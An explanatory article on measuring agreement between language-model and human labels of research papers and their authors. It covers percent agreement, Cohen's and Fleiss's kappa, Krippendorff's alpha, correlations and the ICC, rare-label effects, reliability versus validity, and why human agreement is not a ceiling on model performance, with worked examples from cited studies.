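# Agreement between language models and human raters when labelling research papers and their authors

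## What is labelled and how agreement is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read a paper and answer set questions about it. Researchers who study science itself use them to turn thousands of papers into a table with one row per paper and one column per question: the topic, the method of evaluation, the central idea, the authors' apparent skills. People used to fill in these tables by hand, and they usually still fill in a small part as a check. A rater is a person or model that assigns labels, and a codebook is the set of written instructions that define each label and when it applies. How much researchers can trust a model's table depends on how closely its labels match those of human raters and how closely human raters match one another.

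The main reason for giving the work to a model is cost. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined how papers in natural language processing (NLP) describe the people who label their data. Twelve raters, from master's students to professors, labelled 41 papers by hand, at an estimated cost of €6,300 in staff time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, then applied the same 26 categories to a larger set and produced records for 1,603 papers at a cost of €8,300. Labelling a paper therefore cost about €150 by hand and €5 by model. This comparison somewhat favours the model, because the hand labelling included at least two independent readings of every paper and a discussion of the disagreements, but a single human reading would still have cost many times more. For *Capability-Aware Early-Stage Research Idea Evaluation*, Jie, Chu and Wang (2026) downloaded 25,889 submissions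 to two machine-learning conferences and used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, to extract ideas and author skills. At €150 each, labelling that collection by hand would cost close to €4 million.

### Kinds of label

Some labels record facts that a paper states, such as how many people labelled the data, what they earned and which agreement measure the authors used. A rater can point to the relevant sentence, and the usual mistake is to overlook it. Other labels require interpretation, such as whether the people who labelled the data count as experts. Kunilovskaya and colleagues included both kinds in one codebook. Their human raters' chance-corrected agreement was above 0.8 (where 1 is perfect) for pay, demographic details and agreement measures. It was lower for expertise, recruitment and quality control, which the researchers attributed mainly to incomplete descriptions in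 the papers. It was also lower for whether a paper makes its labelling guidelines available, although this seems to be a factual question. The average over all categories was 0.585, which does not represent either group well.

Free text and ratings have no single right answer. In their prompt for a paper's core idea, Jie and colleagues ask for three sentences covering the problem, the method and the innovations. Two careful readers could both answer accurately without writing any of the same sentences. In a second prompt, they ask for a rating of the author group, from low to very high, in skills such as mathematical derivation, experimental design and data collection. These ratings have an order, so one can say that two raters were close, but nobody can look up which of them was right.

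Some labels about authors can be checked against facts, while others are matters of judgement. Jie and colleagues took affiliation, country and position from the profiles that authors keep on OpenReview, the website through which many machine-learning conferences handle submissions. Career stage has no such record, but a researcher can ask the authors. Records go out of date and people misreport, but a model's guess that a first author is a doctoral student is still either right or wrong, so one can count the errors. Expertise is a matter of judgement. Jie and colleagues acknowledge that in practice only the authors can estimate their own capabilities, or others can infer them from the work. Even a self-estimate is an opinion, though a well-informed one. The same prompt also asks the model to estimate the computing time and money that went into the paper, which the authors would know, so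 a single paragraph of output mixes both kinds of claim.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label:

P = (items with the same label) / (all items)

With more raters, one averages P over the pairs. The measure is easy to read, but two raters who tossed coins over a yes-or-no question would still agree half of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen published in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

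κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

C is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but kept the same total of each label. If one rater says yes to a share *a* of the papers and the other to a share *b*, then C = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). The numerator of kappa is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at chance level and negative below it.

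Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time. In *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026), two people and a model pipeline labelled the same 96 papers, so the study relied mainly on Fleiss's kappa, a related measure for three or more raters. It also reported Cohen's kappa and percent agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha is more general still. It works for any number of raters, tolerates missing labels and covers names, ranks and numbers. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

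α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

For two raters, a yes-or-no label and no gaps, this becomes

α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

where d is the number of papers on which the raters differ, n is the number of labels from both raters together (twice the number of papers), and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of noes and yeses among them. For ordered or numerical labels, each disagreement counts in proportion to its squared distance. Krippendorff works through a small dataset of four raters and twelve items with seven labels missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are mere names, 0.815 if they are ranks and 0.849 if they are numbers, because most of the disagreements lie between neighbouring values. A study that reports alpha without the type of scale leaves out something the reader needs.

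Kappa and alpha are usually close. They differ when the two raters use a label at different rates, which can easily happen when one of them is a model. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 papers. If one says yes to 60 papers and the other to 70, kappa is 0.13. If the second rater says yes to only 30, kappa doubles to 0.26, even though the raters now differ more on how common the label is. Kappa rises because C is calculated from each rater's own totals, and chance agreement is less likely when those totals are far apart. Alpha pools both raters' labels before estimating chance agreement, and it rises less, from 0.13 to 0.20.

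### When a label is rare

Two pairs of raters could each agree on 90 of 100 papers when one pair uses a label that applies to half of the papers and the other uses a label that rarely applies.

| | Common label | Rare label |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 2 |
| Both say no | 45 | 88 |
| Only the first rater says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
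| Agreement expected by chance (C) | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 |

In the first case, each rater says yes to 50 papers, so C = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the second, each says yes to 7 papers, so C = 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.8698 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698), or about 0.23. Two raters who say no to nearly every paper will agree on nearly every paper whether or not they read them, which leaves little room for agreement above chance.

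Whether a kappa of 0.23 is too harsh depends on what the labels are for. At least one rater said yes to twelve papers, but both said yes to only two of them. The low kappa is appropriate if the labels are used to collect papers with the rare feature, because the two raters would produce mostly different collections. But anyone who only wants to know how common the feature is would get 7% from either rater.

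The low figure is also very uncertain. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, a guide for medical researchers, gives an approximate standard error for kappa, √[P(1 − P) / (N(1 − C)²)], where N is the number of items. For the common label, the standard error is 0.06 and the 95% confidence interval is 0.68 to 0.92. For the rare label, the standard error is 0.23 and the interval is −0.22 to 0.68, which ranges from worse than chance to fairly good agreement. The approximation is crude when so few papers carry the label, but kappa is still unstable in the rare case. If the raters had both said yes to just one of the papers they disagreed on, kappa would rise from 0.23 to 0.35 for the rare label, compared with 0.80 to 0.82 for the common one.

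Published studies show that agreement can be high while kappa is low. McHugh describes a comparison of human and automated detection of abnormal biological samples with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.555, and concludes that a laboratory director cannot tell from kappa alone whether there is a problem. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked a model's annotations and found nearly all of them correct, but the kappa among the experts was 0.067. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of exactly 0.000 on tasks where one rater gave the same label throughout. This follows from the formula. If one rater always says yes, the raters agree whenever the other says yes, which is also the agreement C predicts, so P − C is zero however high P is. In the hand-labelled set used by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, no paper reported the political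 orientation of the people labelling the data, so agreement on that category was perfect but told them next to nothing. So few papers reported nation of origin that alpha among the human raters was negative for that category.

Some researchers address this problem with a different correction. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* reports a prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which for a yes-or-no label is 2P − 1 and so adds no information to percent agreement. It is 0.80 in both columns of the table above. *Move Fast and Mend Things* uses Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement shrinks as one label comes to dominate. AC1 is 0.80 for the common label and 0.89 for the rare one, so it is higher for the pair of raters who could not find the same papers. High values on both statistics show that disagreements are few, but they give little evidence that the raters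 can pick out the exceptions, since a rater who gave everything the dominant label would also score well. McHugh advises computing both percent agreement and kappa. For rare labels, the four counts themselves are more informative than any of these coefficients, and they fit on one line.

### Correlation and agreement between scores

For scores, many studies report a correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

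r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are the two raters' scores for the same paper, x̄ and ȳ are each rater's average scores, and the sums run over all papers. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it depends only on how each rater orders the papers. Without ties, it simplifies to 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a paper's two ranks and n is the number of papers.

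Both formulas can give a correlation of 1 even when the raters' scores differ. Suppose two raters judge six author groups for experimental design, from 1 (low) to 4 (very high). The first gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. The second rates every group one level higher, giving 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4. Both correlations are 1, although the raters never gave the same group the same level.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) can register the difference. In the words of Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, it is the ratio of the "variance of interest" to the total variance. Applied to papers, it is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between papers. It has several forms, and two of them matter most here:

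ICC for consistency = (R − E) / (R + (k − 1)E)

ICC for absolute agreement = (R − E) / (R + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(J − E))

There are k raters and n papers. R, J and E are mean squares from a standard analysis of variance. R measures the variation between papers, J the variation between the raters' averages, and E the remaining variation. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, describe consistency as how well y = x + c holds for some constant c, and absolute agreement as how well y = x holds. In the example R is 1.6, J is 3 and E is 0, so consistency is 1.6/1.6 and absolute agreement is 1.6/2.6.

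| Measure | Second rater always one level higher |
|---|---|
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | 1.00 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.62 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, scores as numbers | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa, levels as names | −0.29 |
| Percent agreement | 0% |

Six correct calculations on the same twelve numbers give results ranging from perfect agreement to worse than chance. A constant shift in the scores does no harm if they are used to pick the strongest tenth of author groups, and researchers who know about the shift can subtract it. But it invalidates a claim such as "most author groups are highly skilled in experimental design". Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both forms of the ICC whenever they differ, because the gap indicates a systematic difference between raters. If a study of model scores reports only a correlation, readers can't tell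 whether the model's scores are systematically higher or lower than the human raters' scores.

Scores have a similar problem to rare labels. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which concerns summaries of court decisions, one set of quality ratings matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point. Weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones, was still −0.11 because almost all of the ratings were at the same level. In the same work, linearly weighted kappa was 0.91 for a count that was well spread over different values. The ICC is affected in the same way. Koo and Li warn that a low ICC may reflect a lack of variety among the things rated, and they suggest at least 30 varied items and three raters. If nearly every paper in a sample comes from a strong laboratory, all raters will look unreliable on author skill.

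Which measure to use follows from the kind of label.

| Label | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | Whether the paper reports what raters earned | Percent agreement with kappa; alpha if there are more than two raters or gaps |
| Interpreted category | Whether the raters count as experts | The same, with the counts if the category is rare |
| Ordered level | Author skill from low to very high | Weighted kappa or alpha for ranks; Spearman if only the order matters |
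| Numerical score | Quality out of 100 | ICC for absolute agreement or alpha for numbers; Pearson as an addition |
| Free text | The core idea in three sentences | None directly: someone must first mark each text as accurate or not, or score it |

### Reliability and validity

Everything so far measures reliability, the extent to which repeated or independent ratings of the same item agree. Validity is the extent to which a label captures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Similarly, a language model that gives a paper the same label on every run is reliable, but the label may still be wrong.

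Even specialists can easily confuse agreement with correctness. McHugh treats percent agreement as the percentage of the data that is correct, so that 80% agreement means 20% error. This inference fails when two raters make the same mistake, because they still agree. McHugh also quotes Cohen's observation that there is typically no criterion for deciding whether a judgment is correct.

A labelling rule can also gain reliability by losing validity. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) explains that, for political texts, a rule that counts a keyword is trivial to repeat but usually misses part of the concept, while a rule that leaves more to the reader's judgment comes closer to the concept but produces more disagreement. For research papers, a codebook might label an author group strong in theory whenever its paper contains the word "theorem".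 Raters would almost always agree, but they would give that label even to groups that only cite someone else's theorem.

When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote an underspecified codebook with clearer definitions and explicit rules for mixed cases, alpha among three human raters rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. But they warn that forcing every unclear text into a default category can raise agreement while reducing validity.

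Researchers can check whether an affiliation or job title is correct by looking at the record, but they have no such record for a capability rating. If human raters and a model both take fluent prose and polished figures as signs of a skilled team, their agreement will be just as high whether or not those features reflect skill.

### Thresholds and the human baseline

Many papers call their agreement good because it meets a fixed threshold, but the thresholds differ. On one widely used scale, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". McHugh attributes this scale to Cohen, while *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* credits Landis and Koch, who gave no evidence for the cut-offs when they published them in 1977. McHugh finds the scale too lenient and considers any kappa below 0.60 inadequate. *Statistically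 Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025) cites 0.60 as an industry standard and 0.80 as the minimum in many texts. Social scientists who use alpha commonly want at least 0.800 but accept 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Koo and Li say that no standard values exist for the ICC, but offer 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 as rough boundaries. The meaning of 0.8 also varies between texts. McHugh mentions 80% as a common minimum for percent agreement, which is equivalent to a kappa of only 0.60 when a label applies to half of the items.

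These thresholds are reasonable as conventions, but they can't define good raters, because the same raters can meet a threshold on one task and miss it on another. Suppose two people each choose the right label 85% of the time and their errors are independent. With two equally common labels, their kappa is 0.49. With ten equally common labels, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, it is 0.69. They would miss McHugh's threshold on the first task and meet it on the second. How much agreement is enough also depends on how the labels will be used, as Liljequist and colleagues say of the ICC. Some errors that are tolerable in a rough count of topics across a field would be intolerable in a list of named authors.

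A better comparison is the human baseline, which is the agreement between human raters who labelled the same items independently. Nakamura and colleagues measured this baseline for 14 tasks drawn from published political science. Three doctoral students labelled 100 texts per task without discussing hard cases, using the same codebooks as 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026. In the seven tasks where the humans agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the humans averaged 0.28 and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44. A model with an alpha of 0.44 would be well below the human baseline in the first group and above it in the second, but it would fail any of the usual thresholds in both.

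The human baseline has to come from the same items as the model's score, because kappa depends on how common the label is. Suppose a model and a human rater are each right on 95% of papers, whichever label applies, and their errors are independent. Their kappa is 0.81 on a sample where half of the papers carry the label, but 0.45 where only 5% do. A researcher who tested the model on the second sample and took the human baseline from the first would wrongly report that the model did much worse than humans.

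The human baseline also has to use the same measure as the model's score. Human raters in Nakamura and colleagues' study had 90.0% agreement and an alpha of 0.372 when spotting commercial issues, compared with 88.0% and 0.734 for fiscal policy. Spotting commercial issues therefore looks like the easier task by percentage agreement but much the harder one by alpha. The number of raters behind each score matters too. Koo and Li point out that the ICC for an average of several raters is generally higher than the ICC for one, so a single model run needs to be compared with single human raters.

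Agreement also depends on who the human raters were. Nakamura and colleagues gave their raters no training or practice round, and they say that a trained team would probably have agreed more. The human baseline therefore describes particular people using a particular codebook, and a model may be able to exceed it. When a model agrees poorly with human labels, the problem may be in the model's setup or in the labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.222 between a model's scores and those of experts on ten conversations, and names a poor prompt and poor reference labels as possible causes.

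Small samples limit all such comparisons. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which covers 24 papers on microbes and cancer, initially used alpha but found that, with three or four raters per question, changing a single answer moved it a great deal. Even with 100 papers and an evenly split label, a kappa of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ±0.12. Many reported gaps between a model and its human baseline are smaller than that.

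## What human agreement limits: theory and simulations

A model can sometimes agree with human labels more closely than human raters agree with each other, as a few lines of algebra show. Many researchers nevertheless treat the human baseline as a ceiling on any rater's agreement with human labels, so that a model that matches it cannot improve and a model that beats it has a suspicious score. *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) collects six statements of this idea from research on language processing, including one that the average agreement between human raters limits "the accuracy of any classifier". Neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional search service could find a source that establishes this limit, although part of the reasoning behind it is sound.

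### The case for a ceiling

Suppose two experts label whether each paper's main contribution is theoretical, and they disagree on three papers in ten. No record can settle these cases, because a theoretical contribution is whatever competent readers take it to be. When the experts disagree, there is no single correct label for a model to match, and any label that agrees with one expert contradicts the other. A model that agrees very closely with one expert may just have learned that expert's habits.

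Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, makes the argument statistically, using 343 web pages that people had rated for controversy. Foley simulated human raters, for instance by drawing a prediction at random from the labels people had given each page, and scored them by AUC, the probability that a controversial page ranks above an uncontroversial one. When Foley drew both the prediction and the "truth" this way, the median AUC was 0.852, slightly below the 0.856 that the best published classifier had already reached. Foley concluded that a classifier that beats a reasonable model of a human may be learning noise, and that nobody should believe further improvements on this dataset until it has more labels.

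Foley is right that 343 pages with disputed labels can't distinguish between two good classifiers. But every simulated rater in the study imitates a human, so the simulations can't show how well a better rater would score. The results also depend heavily on the method of imitation, with the median AUC ranging from 0.639 to 0.890 across six versions.

A model can't predict a human rater's random slip on a paper whose label it has never seen, because the slip has no connection with the paper's text. It can fit random slips only if someone tunes the model or its prompt on the same labels they later use to test it. But a model can carry consistent human habits over to new papers, such as calling any paper with equations theoretical.

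Errors in the labels do limit a model's score, but the limit is the accuracy of the labels, not the agreement between raters. Two raters usually agree with each other less often than either is correct. An estimated 97.1% of the test labels are correct in *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished. A perfect model would therefore score about 97.1%, and a much higher score would mean agreeing with the labellers' mistakes.

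### Ratings as a true value plus error

When two humans are compared, both bring errors to the comparison. When a perfect rater is compared with a human, only the human does. The standard way to make this exact is to write each rating as an underlying value plus an error:

X = T + E

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply this old model from psychology and survey research to labels for machine learning. X is one human's rating of a paper, and T is the value that the rating should capture. For a matter of judgement with no answer key, one can define T as the average rating that a very large group of competent readers would give. That average is a stable target even if individual readers often disagree.

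Assume that the errors average zero, are equally large for both humans, and are unrelated to T and to each other. The two humans then have only T in common. Writing V for variance, their correlation is

r = V(T) / [V(T) + V(E)]

which is also the reliability of a single rating. A perfect rater reports T itself, so its correlation with either human is

V(T) / √{V(T) × [V(T) + V(E)]} = √r

Two experts who independently rated authors' expertise had a correlation of r = 0.35. Under these assumptions, a perfect rater would correlate with each of them at √0.35, or about 0.59. The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is always larger than the number itself, so when r is in that range, a perfect rater always correlates more strongly with each human rater than the human raters do with each other.

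An imperfect rater can also beat the human baseline, r. The general rule is the attenuation formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. As *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives it, the observed correlation between two measures equals the correlation between their true values multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a model gives the same scores on every run and correlates with T at q, it correlates with a human at q√r, which exceeds r whenever q exceeds √r. Since √r is also a single human's correlation with T, a model that beats the baseline tracks T more closely than one human does.

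Models whose scores vary from run to run have a lower ceiling. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) calculates the ceiling as the square root of the product of human and model reliability. If a model's scores correlate at 0.9 between runs, the ceiling in the example drops from 0.59 to 0.56. The rule also holds when some papers are harder to rate than others. In *Rho-Perfect*, Cumlin (2026) derives the correlation between a perfect predictor and human ratings when the size of rating errors differs between items. Cumlin shows that the square of this correlation still estimates how well the ratings would correlate with those from a repeat of the same study.

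### Averages of several raters

Researchers often compare a model with the average of several humans, in which independent errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

A perfect rater correlates with this average at √R, and one more human, who was not part of the average, correlates with it at √(rR). With r at 0.35, the figures are:

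| Humans averaged | Reliability of the average | One more human's correlation with it | Perfect rater's correlation with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.95 |

These predictions match real ratings well. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the fluency of 140 recordings of language learners. The reliability was 0.371 for a single rating and 0.979 for the average. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the average, and the measured correlation was 0.62. A perfect rater would have had a correlation of 0.99 with the average.

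Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the Spearman-Brown formula on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people rated for similarity. Reliability was 0.59 for one rating and 0.95 for the average of 13. They then repeated the exercise twice with new raters. Given two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted the reliability of averages of up to 13.

WordSim-353 also shows how the ceiling assumption can mislead researchers. Agreement between individual raters is about 0.6, but this is the wrong limit for models, because researchers test them against the average of the 13 ratings, with which a perfect rater would correlate at about 0.97. By 2015, language models had reached the level of human agreement on this and similar datasets. Felix Hill, Roi Reichart and Anna Korhonen concluded that the datasets could not guide further progress, and they collected a new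 one.

The same mismatch can make a model look better than it is. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a language model's scores correlated with the average of 16 experts much more closely than the experts correlated with one another. The paper takes this as a sign that the model follows expert opinion more consistently than single experts follow each other. But the last row of the table shows that a typical seventeenth expert would also correlate more closely with the average of the 16 (0.56) than with another single expert (0.35). A fair comparison would measure the model and one expert against the same average of the other experts.

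### Yes-or-no labels

Suppose two humans each give the right yes-or-no label to 90% of papers, and all raters' mistakes are independent. Both humans are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of papers and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. With only two possible labels, they also agree when both are wrong, so they agree on 82% in total. A perfect rater agrees with each of them on 90%, and a model that is right 95% of the time agrees with each on 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. Any model with an accuracy above 90% will agree with each human more often than the humans agree with each other.

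If half of the papers carry the label, kappa is 0.64 between the humans and 0.80 between a human and the perfect rater. Since 0.80 is the square root of 0.64, the rule for ratings also holds for these labels. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) explain in *Cross-replication Reliability* that kappa equals the correlation when there are two labels and both raters use each label at the same rate. They also propose using the attenuation formula for kappa, as an approximation.

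Disagreement between two humans limits a third rater's average percent agreement with them, whatever we assume about truth or error. On a yes-or-no label, the third rater can match both humans when they agree, but always matches exactly one when they disagree. If the humans agree on a share P of papers, the third rater's average agreement with them is therefore at most P + (1 − P)/2. For the experts who disagreed on three papers in ten, this limit is 85%, compared with their 70% agreement with each other.

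### Systems and simulations that beat the baseline

Real systems scored higher than human agreement before LLMs existed. Boguslav and Cohen looked for published cases and found 20 systems in six papers, on tasks such as identifying heart attacks in health records and stress errors in learners' German. The papers mostly reported performance as F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the system's positive labels that were correct and the share of actual positives that it found. The median system score was 0.836, against a median human agreement of 0.75.

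Boguslav and Cohen were searching for counterexamples, so their 20 systems prove that a model can beat the baseline but not that models often do. Some of the margin may also come from comparing F1 with published agreement figures, which Boguslav and Cohen justify by saying that kappa and F1 coincide when chance agreement is close to zero. That is reasonable for marking phrases in a text, but not for yes-or-no labels. If two raters each say yes to 50 of 100 papers and agree on 90, their kappa is 0.80 and their F1 is 0.90. This gap of 0.10 is larger than the median margin of 0.08 among the 20 systems. The strongest case is a 2015 competition on dating events in clinical notes, where a few systems exceeded even the agreement between the human raters and the adjudicator who settled the final labels.

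Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, removed the problem of mismatched measures with simulations. In the first, each item has a single feature x, drawn from a normal distribution, and each of two simulated humans says yes with probability 1 / (1 + e^−x). Both humans label the same 100 test items, and each labels half of 1,000 training items. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, learns from the training labels and then labels the test items. Over 100 repetitions, the averages were:

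| | Human with human | Model with human |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | about 0.35 |
| F1 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The model agrees with humans more often than they agree with each other because it always gives the more likely label. On an item to which humans say yes 70% of the time, two humans agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, while a model that always says yes agrees with each of them 70% of the time. Although the humans' answers are inconsistent, the tendency behind them is stable, so the model can learn it from many examples. The model's kappa of 0.35 is still below the square root of 0.16, which is 0.40. The square-root rule describes a rater who can report the underlying probability, and a yes-or-no label discards part of that information.

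A second set of simulations made the task harder for the model. Richie and colleagues varied how much the two humans' thresholds for saying yes differed, how consistent the humans were, whether the model lacked a second feature that the humans used, and how random the model's own labels were. They ran each of the 54 combinations 400 times. The model's average F1 was higher than the human baseline in 46 of them, including one they consider realistic, with a human kappa of 0.61, slightly different thresholds and a missing feature of modest importance. The model's lead grew when the humans' thresholds differed more, because the model learned a compromise that was closer to each human than they were to each other.

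In all eight combinations where the model fell short, it lacked a feature that the humans used. In seven of these, its labels were also partly random. In the eighth, the model was consistent, but the humans were also very consistent, had identical thresholds and gave the missing feature half as much weight as the visible one. A model could similarly lack a feature if it is given only a paper's abstract while human raters read the appendices.

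The simulations by Richie and colleagues refute the ceiling, but they don't predict whether a given LLM will beat the baseline. The settings were chosen to produce both outcomes, so the count of 46 is little guide to how often real models beat it. Their model also learned from the two humans' labels. An LLM that works from a codebook usually hasn't seen those labels, so they can't pull its threshold towards a compromise. It may be stricter or more lenient than both humans and fall below their baseline for that reason alone.

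### Estimating accuracy without the true labels

Measuring accuracy directly requires the true labels, which nobody has, so beating the baseline only suggests that a model is more accurate than the humans. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) use only observed agreement to calculate the highest accuracy the average human could have and the lowest the model could have. If the model's lowest possible accuracy is above the average human's highest, the model is more accurate than the average human.

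The limit for humans starts from the fact that two raters agree whenever both are right. Agreement is therefore at least as high as the probability that both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that one human is no less likely to be right on items where another human is right. The probability that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies, which gives

average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between pairs of humans)

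For the two humans who agree on 82% of papers, the limit is 90.6%, just above their actual accuracy of 90%. This version of the limit is exact only when all humans are equally accurate. A more rigorous version includes each human's perfect agreement with themselves in the average, which raises the limit.

The limit for the model is its agreement with the pooled human labels, such as a majority vote:

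model accuracy ≥ agreement between the model and the pooled labels

This requires a second assumption, that when the pooled label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right label as that same wrong one. Cases where the model matches a human mistake are then offset by at least as many where it is right and the humans are wrong.

Suppose three humans are each right on 90% of papers and make independent mistakes. Their majority vote is right on 97.2%. A model that is right on 97%, also with independent mistakes, agrees with the vote on 94.4%. This is above the highest possible human accuracy, which is 90.6%, or 93.8% by the stricter version, so a researcher could conclude that the model passes on either version without knowing any true labels.

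Xu and colleagues found that both assumptions held on two tasks with known answers, in which ten people identified the most common colour or shape in 100 images. For shapes, humans were right 54.2% of the time overall and 58.6% of the time when another human was right. When the pooled label was wrong, the better of two models was right 89.5% of the time.

They then turned to language tasks without known answers. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the stricter limit for humans was 90.4%, and a 2020 model called SemBERT agreed with the pooled labels on 91.9%. With 10,000 test items, the confidence that SemBERT was better than the average human was 99.97%, if the assumptions hold. On a smaller sentiment dataset, a model beat the less strict limit by a similar margin, but the confidence was at most 62%. A few hundred hand-labelled papers would rarely be enough for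 a convincing result by this method.

### When errors are shared

All of these results depend on how the errors are related. Chew and colleagues divide a rating's error into parts that come from the item, the rater's lasting tendencies, and temporary circumstances such as fatigue. Averaging over more raters reduces the error from tendencies and circumstances, which partly cancels out. It doesn't reduce the error from the item, because an ambiguous item can lead every rater to the same mistake.

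For ratings, let S be an error that all human raters share:

X = T + S + E

Suppose T is a group's true skill in experimental design and S is the polish of its writing, which raters mistake for skill. Assume that T and S are unrelated, and that T accounts for 20% of the variance in each human's ratings, S for 40% and independent error for the remaining 40%.

| Rater | Correlation with one human | Correlation with true skill |
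|---|---|---|
| Another human | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Perfect rater of skill | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Model that rates only polish | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Model that follows skill plus polish, as humans do | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The perfect rater now falls well below the human baseline, and a model whose ratings are unrelated to skill beats it. The highest correlation any rater can reach with a human is still 0.77, the square root of the baseline, but reaching it requires reproducing the humans' shared mistake. Averaging more raters makes this worse, because the average converges on T + S. With yes-or-no labels, two humans who mislabel the same 10% of papers agree on every paper, while a perfect rater agrees with them on only 90%.

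Shared errors affect the two limits in Xu and colleagues' method differently. If humans share mistakes with one another, their agreement rises and so does the limit on their accuracy, so the test is harder to pass but still valid. If the model shares the humans' mistakes, the second assumption can fail. A model that copied the pooled labels would agree with them on 100% of papers, and the method would wrongly put its accuracy at 100%. This is a serious concern for LLMs, which learn from human writing and may well have picked up the same habits. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels to check the assumptions, which is feasible for career stage but not for a skill rating.

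When there are no true labels, comparing different groups of raters can reveal habits that the groups don't share. Wong and colleagues had people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur label facial expressions in the same videos, then divided the agreement between two groups by the square root of the product of the agreement within each group. If kappa is 0.6 within each of two groups of researchers but 0.3 between them, the result is 0.5, and at least one group has habits that the other lacks. This comparison will not reveal a mistake that every group makes.

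Some tasks may have no single true label T. Chew and colleagues extend their model to tasks where each rater has their own true label. A theorist and an engineer, for example, might rate a paper's novelty differently because they define novelty differently. Averaging their ratings produces a number that neither would defend, and a perfect rater would have to know whose definition to apply.

### Why a low baseline is an easy bar

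Even with independent errors, a model that beats a low human baseline may still measure the underlying value poorly. A model that matches a baseline correlation of r has a correlation of √r with the underlying value, so it explains a share r of the true variance between papers. At a baseline of 0.35, a model can match human raters while leaving 65% of that variance unexplained.

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) gives a real example. People's ratings of how safe a street looks were so inconsistent that a single rating had a reliability of only 0.138. The model's scores correlated with single ratings at 0.125, almost as well as another person's ratings would. Their correlation with the average rating of each image was higher, at 0.262, but this was only 35% of the estimated ceiling.

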